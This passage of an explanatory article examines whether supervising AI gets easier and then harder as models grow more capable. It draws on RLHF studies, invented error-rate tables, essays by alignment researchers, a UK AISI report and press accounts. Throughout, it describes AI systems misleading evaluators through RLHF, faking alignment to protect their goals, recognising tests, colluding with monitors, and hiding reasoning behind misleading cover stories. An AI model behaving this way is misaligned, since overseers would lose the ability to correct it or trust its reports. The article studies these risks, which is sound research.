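# Does supervising AI get easier and then harder as models become more capable?

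## The claim and the ways to measure difficulty

Supervising an AI system, also called oversight, means judging its outputs or actions well enough to correct it, train it or stop it. The supervisor can be a person, another AI model, or a person working with a model's help. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use people's judgments to train a model. Once it is running, they and their customers have to check what it produces.

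According to one view, supervising AI gets easier and then harder as models become more capable. At first, better models are easier to supervise because they understand more of what people ask, which leaves fewer failures to catch. Later, they become harder to supervise because they can produce wrong or unwanted output that the overseer mistakes for good output. The turning point is the capability level at which the trend reverses.

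GPT-3, an early model, illustrates the kind of failure that goes away as models improve. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said that if someone asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might discuss gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, an answer any parent could reject at a glance. The model was guessing how a random web page containing those words would continue.

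The later kind of failure is harder to spot, even for a specialist. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with passages cited from guidelines and a textbook, and let them revise. When the physician was initially right and the system was wrong, physicians gave up the correct answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they judged that at least one citation supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they judged that none did. The size of the effect is uncertain because these numbers are small and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally. The system's underlying model, Llama-4 Scout, was far from the strongest available in 2026, but it was strong relative to these overseers. It got about 86% of the question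 pool right, while the physicians on their own got 70.8%.

### Where the overseer's judgment enters training

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers feed it a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to whichever word comes next. Nobody has to grade the model's answers at this stage, because the text already contains the correct next word. The resulting model continues whatever document it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first training. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names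 Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

That further training is post-training, and much of it rests on human judgment. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) sets out the recipe that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that answers requests:

1. Hired workers, called labelers, write examples of good responses, and the model trains on them.
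2. Labelers compare the model's outputs and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, trains on these comparisons until it can predict the labelers' choices.
3. The language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well.

In the third step, the reward model replaces the labelers, so the language model learns from their judgment indirectly, including their mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse in this setup: what the developers want, such as a correct program; what a human rater approves within a few minutes; and the automatic score that training increases. If raters favor confident or long-winded answers, the reward model can learn that preference, and training then pushes the language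 model towards confidence and length whether or not its answers are right. A model can therefore come to mislead its evaluators even if nobody intended it and the model has no plan to deceive them.

RLHF is therefore relevant to both halves of the claim. It fixed the Moon-landing failure (InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back), but it also rewards a model for looking right. Newer post-training adds rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one. These rewards still depend on human judgment, because people choose the problems and write the checks.

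### Four measures of difficulty

"Harder to supervise" can mean at least four things.

The overseer's error rate is the share of judgments that are wrong, counting both accepting bad outputs and rejecting good ones. Experimenters can measure it whenever they have a trustworthy answer key.

Difficulty can be measured by the time, money or expertise an overseer needs to reach a chosen standard of accuracy. This can be far more than overseers use in practice. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes for one task, which involved questions about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the answer key came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. The answer key for their programming task had an average of 34 tests per problem, while evaluators in a pilot wrote 2.4 simple ones. When an experiment has a fixed time limit, rising difficulty will appear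 as more errors, but without the limit it might appear only as more time spent.

The undetected failure rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong or unwanted and that the overseer accepts. It equals the model's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the overseer accepts. That second share, the false positive rate, can rise steeply while the undetected failure rate falls, because a better model fails less often.

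Expected harm weights each undetected failure by the damage it does. A failure rate alone can mislead because it counts a wrong film recommendation and a deleted company database equally.

These measures can part company completely. The table below follows three imaginary models, with invented numbers, through 100 outputs each under the same overseer.

| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
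|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Right outputs rejected | 12 | 8 | 19 |
| Overseer's error rate | 20% | 14% | 23% |
| Minutes for a reliable judgment | 5 | 20 | 120 |
| Undetected failure rate | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| Average damage per undetected failure | $10 | $10 | $100 |
| Expected harm per 100 outputs | $80 | $60 | $400 |

As models become more capable, supervision gets steadily easier if difficulty is measured by the undetected failure rate, and steadily harder if it is measured by cost. The error rate and the expected harm both fall and then rise. The error rate rises because the overseer starts rejecting correct work that is too difficult to follow, and the expected harm rises because the strong model gets jobs where mistakes do more harm. The false positive rate goes from 20% to 30% to 80%, so someone who looked only at that measure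 would conclude that supervision was collapsing, while someone who looked only at undetected failures would see nothing wrong.

Measures of difficulty can also disagree in real cases. In the dermatology study, wrong final answers fell from 215 to 128 out of 736 after physicians saw the system's advice, so as a group they judged better with it. Yet Chanda and colleagues warn, with the 15 abandoned answers in mind, that a system can raise average accuracy while making the remaining errors harder to catch.

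The clearest example of the difference between failure rate and harm is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every dimension it could measure, but said in the same passage that it likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them. The company compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the seasoned guide for difficult climbs. Two of Anthropic's reasons directly concern supervision. A more capable model often approaches a task in ways that an ordinary user finds less intuitive, and users have an incentive to watch a reliable model less closely.

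### What to put on the horizontal axis

A curve of difficulty against capability also needs a measure of capability. Researchers have several to choose from, and they do not line up.

Model size, the number of parameters, is the easiest to vary because a developer can train a family of models that differ in little else. But it is a poor guide to whether a model does what people ask. OpenAI's labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that reported this result, opens by stating that making models bigger does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent. This also complicates the Moon-landing example, because GPT-3 was already large and it was post-training that made it follow requests. OpenAI described that training as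 unlocking abilities the model already had.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, accounts for the quantity of data as well as model size. But it reflects the effect of post-training poorly. InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training, yet changed the model's behaviour far more than that share would suggest. Training compute also omits the calculation a model does while answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while answering, and less from size alone. A chart from 2020 to 2026 with either model size or training compute as its axis would therefore mix two kinds of progress.

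General benchmark ability, a model's score across many tests, comes closer to what people mean by "capable". But the same report describes current abilities as "jagged", meaning that a model can excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. A model that scores well above its overseer in general can therefore be well below the overseer on the task at hand. A subtler problem arises when the score comes from human approval. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and cautions that these may partly reflect how well a model suits human preferences. If models learn to win approval without deserving it, that skill would raise their scores and also make them harder to supervise.

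Release date is a convenient stand-in for capability when comparing commercial models, because their makers often keep size and compute secret. But other things also change between releases, including deliberate fixes to a model's behaviour. Anthropic adjusted Mythos Preview's training at several points after seeing reckless behaviour in earlier versions, so a lower failure rate in the final model partly reflects those adjustments.

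Another measure is the capability gap, meaning how much more capable the supervised model is than its overseer. This is the natural axis for the second half of the claim, that supervision gets harder, since whether an error is convincing depends on who is reading. It fits the first half, that supervision gets easier, badly, because whether a model understands a request for an explanation suited to a child has little to do with the overseer's ability. The two halves therefore depend on different variables, and they form a single curve only while the model's ability and the gap rise together.

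### Fixed and improving overseers

If the overseer stays the same, the gap between the model's ability and the overseer's grows as models become more capable. Suppose four successive models score 100, 200, 300 and 400 on some scale of ability, and the same unaided person, who scores 200, supervises them all. The gap is then −100, 0, 100 and 200. If misunderstandings become rarer with each model and convincing errors become more common as the gap widens, supervision may well get easier and then harder.

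If the overseer of the same four models also improves, so that each model faces a person-and-AI team that scores 100 points less than it does, the gap stays at 100. Misunderstandings still become rarer as the models improve, and no widening gap offsets that, so difficulty falls throughout. A study of unaided crowd workers and a study of people with up-to-date AI assistants could therefore report opposite trends and both be correct.

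Help from a model can make an overseer much more accurate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people specialised exam questions, and questions about long stories with only five minutes for each, and let them consult an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone and up to 36 points more accurate than they were unaided. However, the results came from only four participants on each task, and the assistant was not set up to mislead them.

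Methods for strengthening overseers in this way are called scalable oversight, a term with two definitions, both quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). A 2016 definition by Dario Amodei and colleagues concerns making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman and colleagues' definition concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, so it addresses the gap between overseer and system. A method could do well by the first definition and badly by the second. *Comprehension Audits* adds that there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production, so the improving overseer in the arithmetic above is for now more a proposal than a description of practice.

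### Four possible shapes

Given a measure, an axis, a set of tasks and an overseer, four results are possible.

Supervision might only get harder as models become more capable. This would be supported if measured difficulty rose with each increase in capability, starting from the weakest models that can attempt the task. A clear early fall in difficulty would count against it.

Supervision might instead keep getting easier as models become more capable. Evidence for this would have to come from models that already surpass their overseer, because the two-part claim also predicts that difficulty falls among weaker models. Even that evidence could not settle the matter, since difficulty may start to rise only in models more capable than any tested so far.

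To show that supervision gets easier and then harder, a study needs at least three capability levels, with the lowest difficulty in the middle by a margin larger than chance would produce. The overseer, the tasks and the measure all have to stay the same across levels. A study in which small models improve at following instructions can't be combined into one curve with a study in which large models fool their graders if the first counted the models' failures and the second counted the graders' errors. The claim also attributes the later rise in difficulty to convincing but bad output, so a rise that came only from giving stronger models harder tasks would not support it.

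Finally, there may be no single curve. The two-part claim allows for a turning point that arrives sooner on some tasks than on others. It would fail as a general rule if, on the same measure, difficulty turned upwards on some tasks but kept falling on others well after the model had overtaken its overseer, and if repeated experiments showed the same pattern. Engels and colleagues had models play the overseer and the overseen in four games, and found that the benefit of greater general ability varied a good deal from game to game for both roles.

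## Arguments and expert forecasts about the shape of the curve

People who argue for a turning point usually say that as models improve, they fail less often but their remaining failures become harder for overseers to notice. Both trends can continue for a long time without producing a turn. Simple arithmetic shows what else is needed.

### When two opposite trends produce a turn

Let m be the chance that an output fails and d the chance that the overseer notices a failure. The chance that the overseer misses a failure is 1 − d, and the undetected failure rate is m(1 − d). The table uses invented numbers for five capability levels.

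| Level | Chance of failure, m | Chance of noticing, d | False positive rate, 1 − d | Undetected failures, m(1 − d) | Noticed failures, md |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

The undetected failure rate falls until level 3 and then rises, ending higher for the strongest model than for the weakest. This rate is the chance that a model fails multiplied by the false positive rate, the share of failures the overseer misses. At each level the chance of failure falls and the false positive rate rises, so the direction of the product depends on which changes faster. Between levels 2 and 3, the chance of failure halves while the false positive rate grows by two thirds, so the undetected failure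 rate falls (0.5 × 1.67 = 0.83). Between levels 3 and 4, the chance of failure drops by only a fifth while the false positive rate more than doubles, so the undetected failure rate rises (0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76).

The general condition follows from the rule for differentiating a product. Write f for 1 − d, and a prime for the rate of change as capability rises. Then

(mf)′ / (mf) = m′/m + f′/f

The curve is flat where the right-hand side is zero, so that −m′/m = f′/f. At that point, the proportional fall in m equals the proportional rise in f (which is 1 − d). For the curve to go down and then up, m must fall proportionally faster than f rises before that point, and more slowly after it. This rule is exact only for small changes, because f must double to offset a halving of m. Between levels 1 and 2, for example, m falls by 50% and f rises by 50%, but their product falls by 25%.

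Now suppose both trends run at constant proportional rates. If m halves at each step and the false positive rate grows by 50%, the undetected failure rate falls by 25% per step. If the false positive rate grows by 150% instead, the undetected failure rate rises by 25% per step. With m = m₀e^(−αc) and f = f₀e^(βc), where c is capability, the undetected failure rate is m₀f₀e^((β−α)c), which only falls if α is larger than β, only rises if β is larger, and stays flat if they are equal. The false positive rate can't exceed 100%, but this limit can only turn a rise into a fall, which is the reverse of supervision getting easier and then harder. Once the overseer misses everything, the undetected failure rate equals m and falls with it.

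The claim that supervision gets easier and then harder needs more support than the argument that stronger models misunderstand less and mislead better. It also needs a reason why, as models become more capable, failures would start to decline more slowly or the share that overseers miss would start to grow faster.

There is a ceiling on the later rise as well, because an overseer can't accept more failures than a model produces. If a sixth model failed only 4% of the time, its undetected failure rate would be 0.04 at most, below that of levels 4 and 5, even with an overseer who noticed nothing. On this measure a lasting rise requires models that stop improving or get worse. (Expected harm has no such ceiling, since each failure can do more damage.)

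In the last column of the table, failures that the overseer notices fall from 36% of outputs to 1.4%, and they keep falling past the turning point. A developer who counted only those failures would see uninterrupted progress. Detecting the turn requires testing the overseer on cases where the right answer is already known.

Training can also change m and d together, which the table does not show. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 outputs and the overseer notices 75 of the failures. Developers then train away 60 failures of the kind the overseer notices. The overseer now notices 15 of the remaining 40, so d has dropped from 0.75 to 0.375. But the overseer is no worse, and the number of undetected failures is still 25. A falling detection rate can therefore be a by-product of successful training. The undetected failure rate rises only if new failures appear that the overseer misses.

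There are also reasons why d might hold up or improve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats oversight as a balance between demand and capacity, and lists ways automation could lower the demand and raise the capacity. Demand could fall because more capable systems may make fewer errors than people. Capacity could rise because AI systems leave extensive logs of their work and developers can monitor them more continuously than human employees would accept.

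Capacity can also run short because there is too much to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI output may overwhelm overseers long before any of it is beyond expert understanding. Someone with 40 hours a week to review 400 outputs has six minutes for each. With 4,000 outputs, that falls to 36 seconds, and d drops even though no single output is harder to judge.

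### Losing access to ground truth

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), an essay adapted from an internal company document, Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave a reason to expect the pace to change. He uses "alignment" to mean getting a model to behave as people want, and to do so for reasons that will still apply in situations nobody can check.

Hubinger's argument rests on ground truth, a verdict on an output that the overseer can trust. As long as a person can read the record of what a model did and tell whether something was wrong, developers can fix the fault, look again and repeat. If the model is smarter than the person, its work may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. Without a verdict they can trust, developers can't keep finding and fixing faults this way. In the terms of the small model, losing ground truth makes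 d fall faster and m fall more slowly, which is what a turn requires.

In November 2025 Hubinger wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. Reviewers sometimes wanted an AI assistant for long transcripts, but only because there was so much to read. He considered most models at the time pretty well aligned.

He says much less about the first half of the claim, that supervision gets easier. He remarks only that overseeing systems less smart than humans should not be that hard. He therefore describes supervision as easy at first and hard later, but gives no reason for it to get easier before it gets hard.

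One further argument in the essay for why failures would become harder to notice concerns the models' skill. The misaligned models that researchers have found so far tend to write out their bad reasoning and misbehave in scenarios staged to tempt them. Some try to hide their misalignment but are not very good at it, and Hubinger expects that to change.

Another of Hubinger's arguments concerns the characters, or personas, that a language model can imitate. A weak model can try to write as a superintelligent AI would, but it will do this badly, so reward-based training will favour other characters. A stronger model can do it well, so training may favour the superintelligent character. If that character were misaligned, it would be much better at concealment than the melodramatic blackmailers seen in today's tests, who Hubinger thinks are drawn from fiction. He concedes that the argument is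 a bit weird, and he reports no experiment that isolates the effect.

Hubinger worries most about training models on tasks that require influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. These tasks reward acquiring resources and power, and may produce a model with stable long-term goals. Most such models would have an incentive to look aligned during training, because that would protect their goals from being changed. Once a model does that, training on outcomes no longer corrects its goals, because the outcomes already look right. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and in late 2025 he still found it the most concerning, though developers had barely begun such training. If he is right, the ability to detect misalignment could fall abruptly, and the timing would depend on the kind of training as well as the model's capability.

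Others who agree with Hubinger about the danger place the turning point at different levels of capability. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, places it where systems become more powerful than humans, because the range of things they could do, including hiding their actions, then expands radically. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, places it later, when models are "qualitatively very superhuman". He also told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected.

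Adrià Garriga-Alonso doubts that there is much to fear, and left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would suffice. He argues that pretraining on human text already gives models a fair understanding of human values, which supports the claim that supervision gets easier at first. On the claim that it later gets harder, he thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each mistake, because progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. This is a good reply to people who think alignment has to work on the first try, but a weaker one to Hubinger, since developers can learn only from mistakes that somebody notices.

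### Oversight of a model's internals

Hubinger thinks behavioural oversight, which judges what a model does, is very likely to get harder and harder as models become more capable. But he sees no fundamental reason why cognitive oversight, which uses interpretability to study a model's internal workings, must get harder with scale. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but it is not clear that it can better avoid thinking about the act while performing it.

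Even if that is right, interpretability could still get harder for some other reason. Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, had sketched such a possibility in a curve that Hubinger published in 2019, which plots how interpretable models are against how strong they are. On this curve, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones fall into a "valley of confused abstractions", where their internal concepts are muddled. Interpretability then rises to a peak, where models use crisp concepts that people recognise, and falls again as the concepts become alien.

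If this sketch is right, models get harder to understand, then easier, then harder again as they become more capable. A researcher who started in the valley, where difficulty first peaks, would find that understanding models gets easier and then harder. One who started with the simplest models and stopped in the valley would find only that it gets harder.

Olah does not want anyone to lean on it. Replying to a forum post titled *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he wrote that he had made the graph for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He did give examples, all from networks that classify images:

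- A network for recognising handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer, meaning no layer between input and output.
- Adding a single hidden layer makes it very hard to understand.
- Large convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, are perhaps slightly easier.
- AlexNet, a well-known network trained on photographs, is noticeably more interpretable, and its successor InceptionV1 more so again.

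He says these observations are neither rigorous nor systematic. They cover only the valley and the climb out of it, not the final fall, which is the part that matters for the claim that supervision eventually gets harder.

Even the climb may have little to do with model strength. Olah originally proposed that weak networks can't express the right concept and rely instead on a tangle of bad rules of thumb. But he also suggests that the harder photograph datasets may have left networks less room to memorise individual examples, in which case the data would explain the climb. Another possible explanation is superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. He thinks superposition is the main influence in language models, and that they are quite different from vision models.

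Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the valley exists for language. In the exchange that prompted the post, he pointed out that language models with a single layer are easier to interpret than large ones, the reverse of what Olah had found with images. The post's author replied that today's large models might still be in the valley. That may be right, but the same reply could be made about a decline of any length, so the valley hypothesis predicts very little.

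A commenter on the same post offered a more useful way to reconcile the two. Tiny language models may be easy to understand because they hardly do anything. As models grow, the total amount that people can explain could rise while becoming a smaller share of what the models can do. An overseer needs to be able to explain a large share to be assured that nothing harmful is hidden anywhere, but may need only a large total to check for a particular known fault.

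### Leike and Barak on a turn that need not be fatal

Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to lead the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, accepts most of Hubinger's description but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because models were not really superhuman and people could read and understand their outputs. Once people no longer understand what models do on many tasks, improving alignment would be like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem and says nobody has solved it.

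He hopes people won't have to solve it themselves. They would only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned enough for them to trust it with the work. Because the model would be at human level in the field its overseers know best, they could follow what it did. And if human researchers can work out how to align a superintelligence, a system vastly more capable than people, then a model of equal ability can too. On this plan, people only need to be able to supervise models up to human level in alignment research, and the automated researchers would work out how to supervise more capable ones.

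Leike acknowledges a problem with the plan, which is that alignment research is what he calls a hard fuzzy task, one without a clear test of success. His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of such tasks but made little progress, and it does not really understand why. He points out that parts of alignment research do have measurable goals. For the rest, he suggests that models could try many ideas, including ones that a person with good taste would skip. People could then filter the findings and have models replicate the most interesting ones.

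A reader disputes this in a comment beneath the essay. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, so replication by more copies adds less confidence than it appears to. People also can't set the fuzzy judgments aside for special review, because a model makes dozens of them whenever it writes code, including which results to plot. If the reader is right, overseers could be able to follow every line of a model's work and still be misled. Leike's confidence that people will understand what a human-level researcher is doing seems better founded for a single piece of work than for a research programme with thousands of them.

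His optimism also draws on experience. Early in 2025 he was worried enough by deceptive and cheating models to write an internal memo, which he says did not age well, since misalignment scores in automated audits fell over the following months. The table at the start of this section gives a reason for caution, because noticed failures decline both before and after a turning point. Falling scores are evidence that developers are fixing the failures they can find, but the scores would look much the same if the models were learning to evade the audit.

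In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that models have arguably passed the level at which reliable and scalable human supervision could make them safe. He had feared that alignment would stop improving at that point as RLHF reached its limits. It kept improving, which he regards as perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far. He connects this with the fact that models have not shown much scheming (covert pursuit of their own aims) or collusion with each other, which allows developers to use models to monitor other models.

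In the invented numbers, a person working alone at level 5 misses 80% of failures, and the undetected failure rate is 0.056. An AI monitor that catches 80% of what the person misses would lower the rate to 0.011, less than half of the lowest value in the table. If the monitor colludes with the model it is watching, the rate returns to 0.056 and could go higher, because a person who trusts the monitor may look less carefully.

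So Barak's forecast depends on how models tend to behave as well as on what they can do. He says that if models become schemers, even measuring their alignment will be hard, because they already understand a good deal about their own situation. He is also less optimistic overall than the point about monitoring suggests. In his view, alignment is improving, but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes, which implies that expected harm may grow even as the failure rate falls. He also rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough to hand the problem to automated researchers. He thinks AI can assist, but people will need many rounds of experiments, and meanwhile companies will keep deploying models where more is at stake.

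The three essays put the turning point in different places. Hubinger puts it where people can no longer judge outputs for themselves, which in late 2025 he thought was still ahead. Leike puts it at the same point, also in the future, but thinks people can get what they need before reaching it. Hubinger calls that a very good plan but doubts it is enough, partly because aligning the automated researcher might itself require solving some of the hard problems. Barak thinks people supervising on their own have probably passed their limit, but people with AI monitors have not reached theirs.

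Some of this disagreement arises because Barak and Hubinger are discussing different aspects of human oversight. Barak is discussing human supervision that is both reliable and scalable, while Hubinger is discussing whether a person reading a transcript can understand it. They can both be right about the same model if its transcripts are comprehensible but far too numerous for people to read. Their disagreement about AI monitors is more substantial, because Barak's optimism depends on the monitors staying honest as they become more capable, and Hubinger's worries about concealment would also apply to them.

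None of the three specifies the tasks, the measure and the capability level at which he would expect a measured curve to turn, so the forecasts are hard to refute. "Easy mode" in particular is consistent with any amount of good news, because easy mode would produce good news.

### AISI's interviews with 25 experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied the subject more systematically in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026). The report draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, along with a literature review and the team's own analysis. It examines whether people can audit a model before release, monitor it in use and investigate incidents afterwards, which is a more modest goal than overseeing superhuman systems well enough to train them.

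The researchers asked which properties of present-day models make oversight possible and what might remove each one. They found more than twenty ways this could happen, which they call degradation pathways. For example, today's models usually reason in text that people and other models can read, but developers might adopt designs in which the reasoning stays inside the network. Models now store their memories as text too, but future ones might use a format that nobody can read, or keep changing their own parameters between sessions. Auditors also depend on models not recognising tests, but some models already recognise them and adjust their behaviour.

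The researchers rated each pathway for likelihood and severity. Likelihood meant the chance that the problem would reach the stated severity before AI research and development is fully automated. They rated it on a scale from British intelligence assessment, on which "likely" means a 55–75% chance. The highest of the four severity grades was for a pathway that would substantially compromise a channel of oversight and leave no clear fallback. Taylor explains in a summary of the report that the ratings are judgments about the period before full automation and do not extend to substantially superhuman systems. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, informed by the interviews, rather than polling the 25 experts.

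The report's central conclusion is that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes, and that newer methods are not mature enough to compensate. The researchers treat each pathway as uncertain and base their conclusion on all of them combined. This reasoning has some merit, since if twenty independent pathways each had a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 88%. But the pathways are not independent, since several have the same causes, and losing one channel would not necessarily mean losing oversight. The number of pathways mostly reflects how many ways the experts could think of for things to go wrong. A comparable search for ways oversight might improve would also have produced a list, and the report discusses many measures that could preserve or strengthen oversight.

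The experts disagreed on points that could change the forecast a good deal. In UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a post that accompanied the report, the institute describes four:

- Will designs that reason in hidden internal states replace those that reason in text? If they do, one of the best sources of evidence disappears.
- Is it enough to watch what a model does, and to block or reverse suspicious actions? If so, developers can rely less on proof that the model itself is aligned.
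- Do staged temptations, known as honeypots, reveal how a model would behave in earnest? Much current testing assumes that they do.
- If developers train a model to be honest or to explain its reasoning, will it stay that way outside training?

Taylor also raises a disagreement about whether models will come to use concepts that people do not have, which is the issue at the far end of Olah's curve.

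Little of this list concerns capability itself, which matters for the two-part claim. Whether a model reasons in readable text is partly a design decision. Two equally capable models could therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to supervise, and a developer could delay the turning point by keeping a readable design. Taylor does regard growing capability as the dominant problem, because more capable models are better at subversion, better at recognising their situation and used for tasks that people find harder to follow. He describes the other pathways as more acute and potentially easier to prevent.

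As of May 2026, UK AISI judged that existing techniques largely worked well. Taylor's verdict was "Not great, not terrible", and he too wondered whether researchers were working under easy conditions. He wrote that people could usually catch models that deliberately did something bad, except possibly when the models passed off low-quality work as good. That exception matters because the second half of the claim, that supervision gets harder, is about convincing but bad work.

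Interviews are good for collecting mechanisms and finding out where informed people disagree, but they can't measure the slope of the curve. The 25 specialists read the same papers and talk to one another, so their views amount to far fewer than 25 independent observations, and people who study oversight may be unusually alert to its weaknesses. The study also asked how oversight would degrade from its present level, so it could not have found an earlier period in which supervision became easier. AISI could check at least the direction of the study's prediction. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the relevant properties were weakening in the institute's tests, some faster than they had anticipated.

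### Laboratory staff and Paul Christiano in November 2026

The essays by Hubinger, Leike and Barak all predate the strongest models of late 2026. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. She also quotes a September post in which Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, warned that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. His warning was about speed, and it doesn't show whether he now thinks people have lost access to ground truth.

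One researcher told Mills that if companies go on to make models that are actually smarter than people, those models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many existing safety schemes will stop working. This closely matches the second half of the two-part claim, that supervision later gets harder, but the researcher expects the change to come in the future. Other sources said the most advanced internal models already sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a misleading cover story for the people monitoring them.

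Those reports are worrying, but they do not settle whether the undetected failure rate has risen. Staff know about a cover story only if somebody noticed it, so each one they described belongs in the last column of the table. The sources did not say how many others went unnoticed, which is the number that matters, and they did not compare these models with earlier ones under the same overseer. The sources are also anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Some of them thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

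Mills's article does give reason to doubt Leike's remark that models are not really superhuman. An unreleased version of Claude had by then produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years. Mathematics is unusually easy to oversee, however, because people can check a proof step by step even if none of them could have found it. Overseers in such a field can still have ground truth when a model is far ahead of them. Hubinger's and Leike's arguments are stronger where no such check exists, for instance in judging whether a research strategy is sound.

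Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and heads the Alignment Research Center, also expects present methods to work for a while and then fall short. Patel (2026) interviewed him for *Paul Christiano* shortly after he joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better graders, and fixes for models that exploit flaws in their training rewards, will help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

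A few generations may not be much time. Christiano also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continues at its current pace, and thought it quite likely that people would lose control at some point during such a rapid acceleration. Like Leike, he hopes AI systems will find the solution along the way. That requires a period when the systems are good enough to do the research and people can still follow it. On Christiano's faster timetable, that period might last only months. Leike had written in January that, as AI takes over more of the research, there might not be much time left to work out how to align a superintelligence.

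## Experiments across model sizes: following instructions and flattering users

Hubinger, Leike and Barak disagree about how the difficulty of supervising AI changes as models become more capable, but none of them measured that relationship. A developer can measure part of it by training several models with the same network design, training text and post-training but different numbers of parameters, then giving them all the same test and plotting their scores against size.

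Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a fairly clean version of this design in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. Their eight models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and all were trained with RLHF on the same human feedback. The researchers also tested each model at several points during RLHF, which let them separate the effect of size from that of more training.

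Comparing models from different companies is cheaper, but it can't separate the effect of size from that of each company's post-training. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models from four developers on questions that invite stereotypes. On one of the two benchmarks, Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, gave fairer answers than all three of Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion. Liu and colleagues credit Phi-3's safety training. They also concluded that models can correct their own bias from 3.8 billion parameters upwards, but Phi-3 was the only model they tested between 1 billion and 7 billion, so the threshold may have more to do with Phi-3 itself than with size.

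Most of these experiments score the model's answers against an answer key and involve no overseer, so even the best-controlled ones can't show whether people notice the model's remaining failures.

### Larger models follow instructions better

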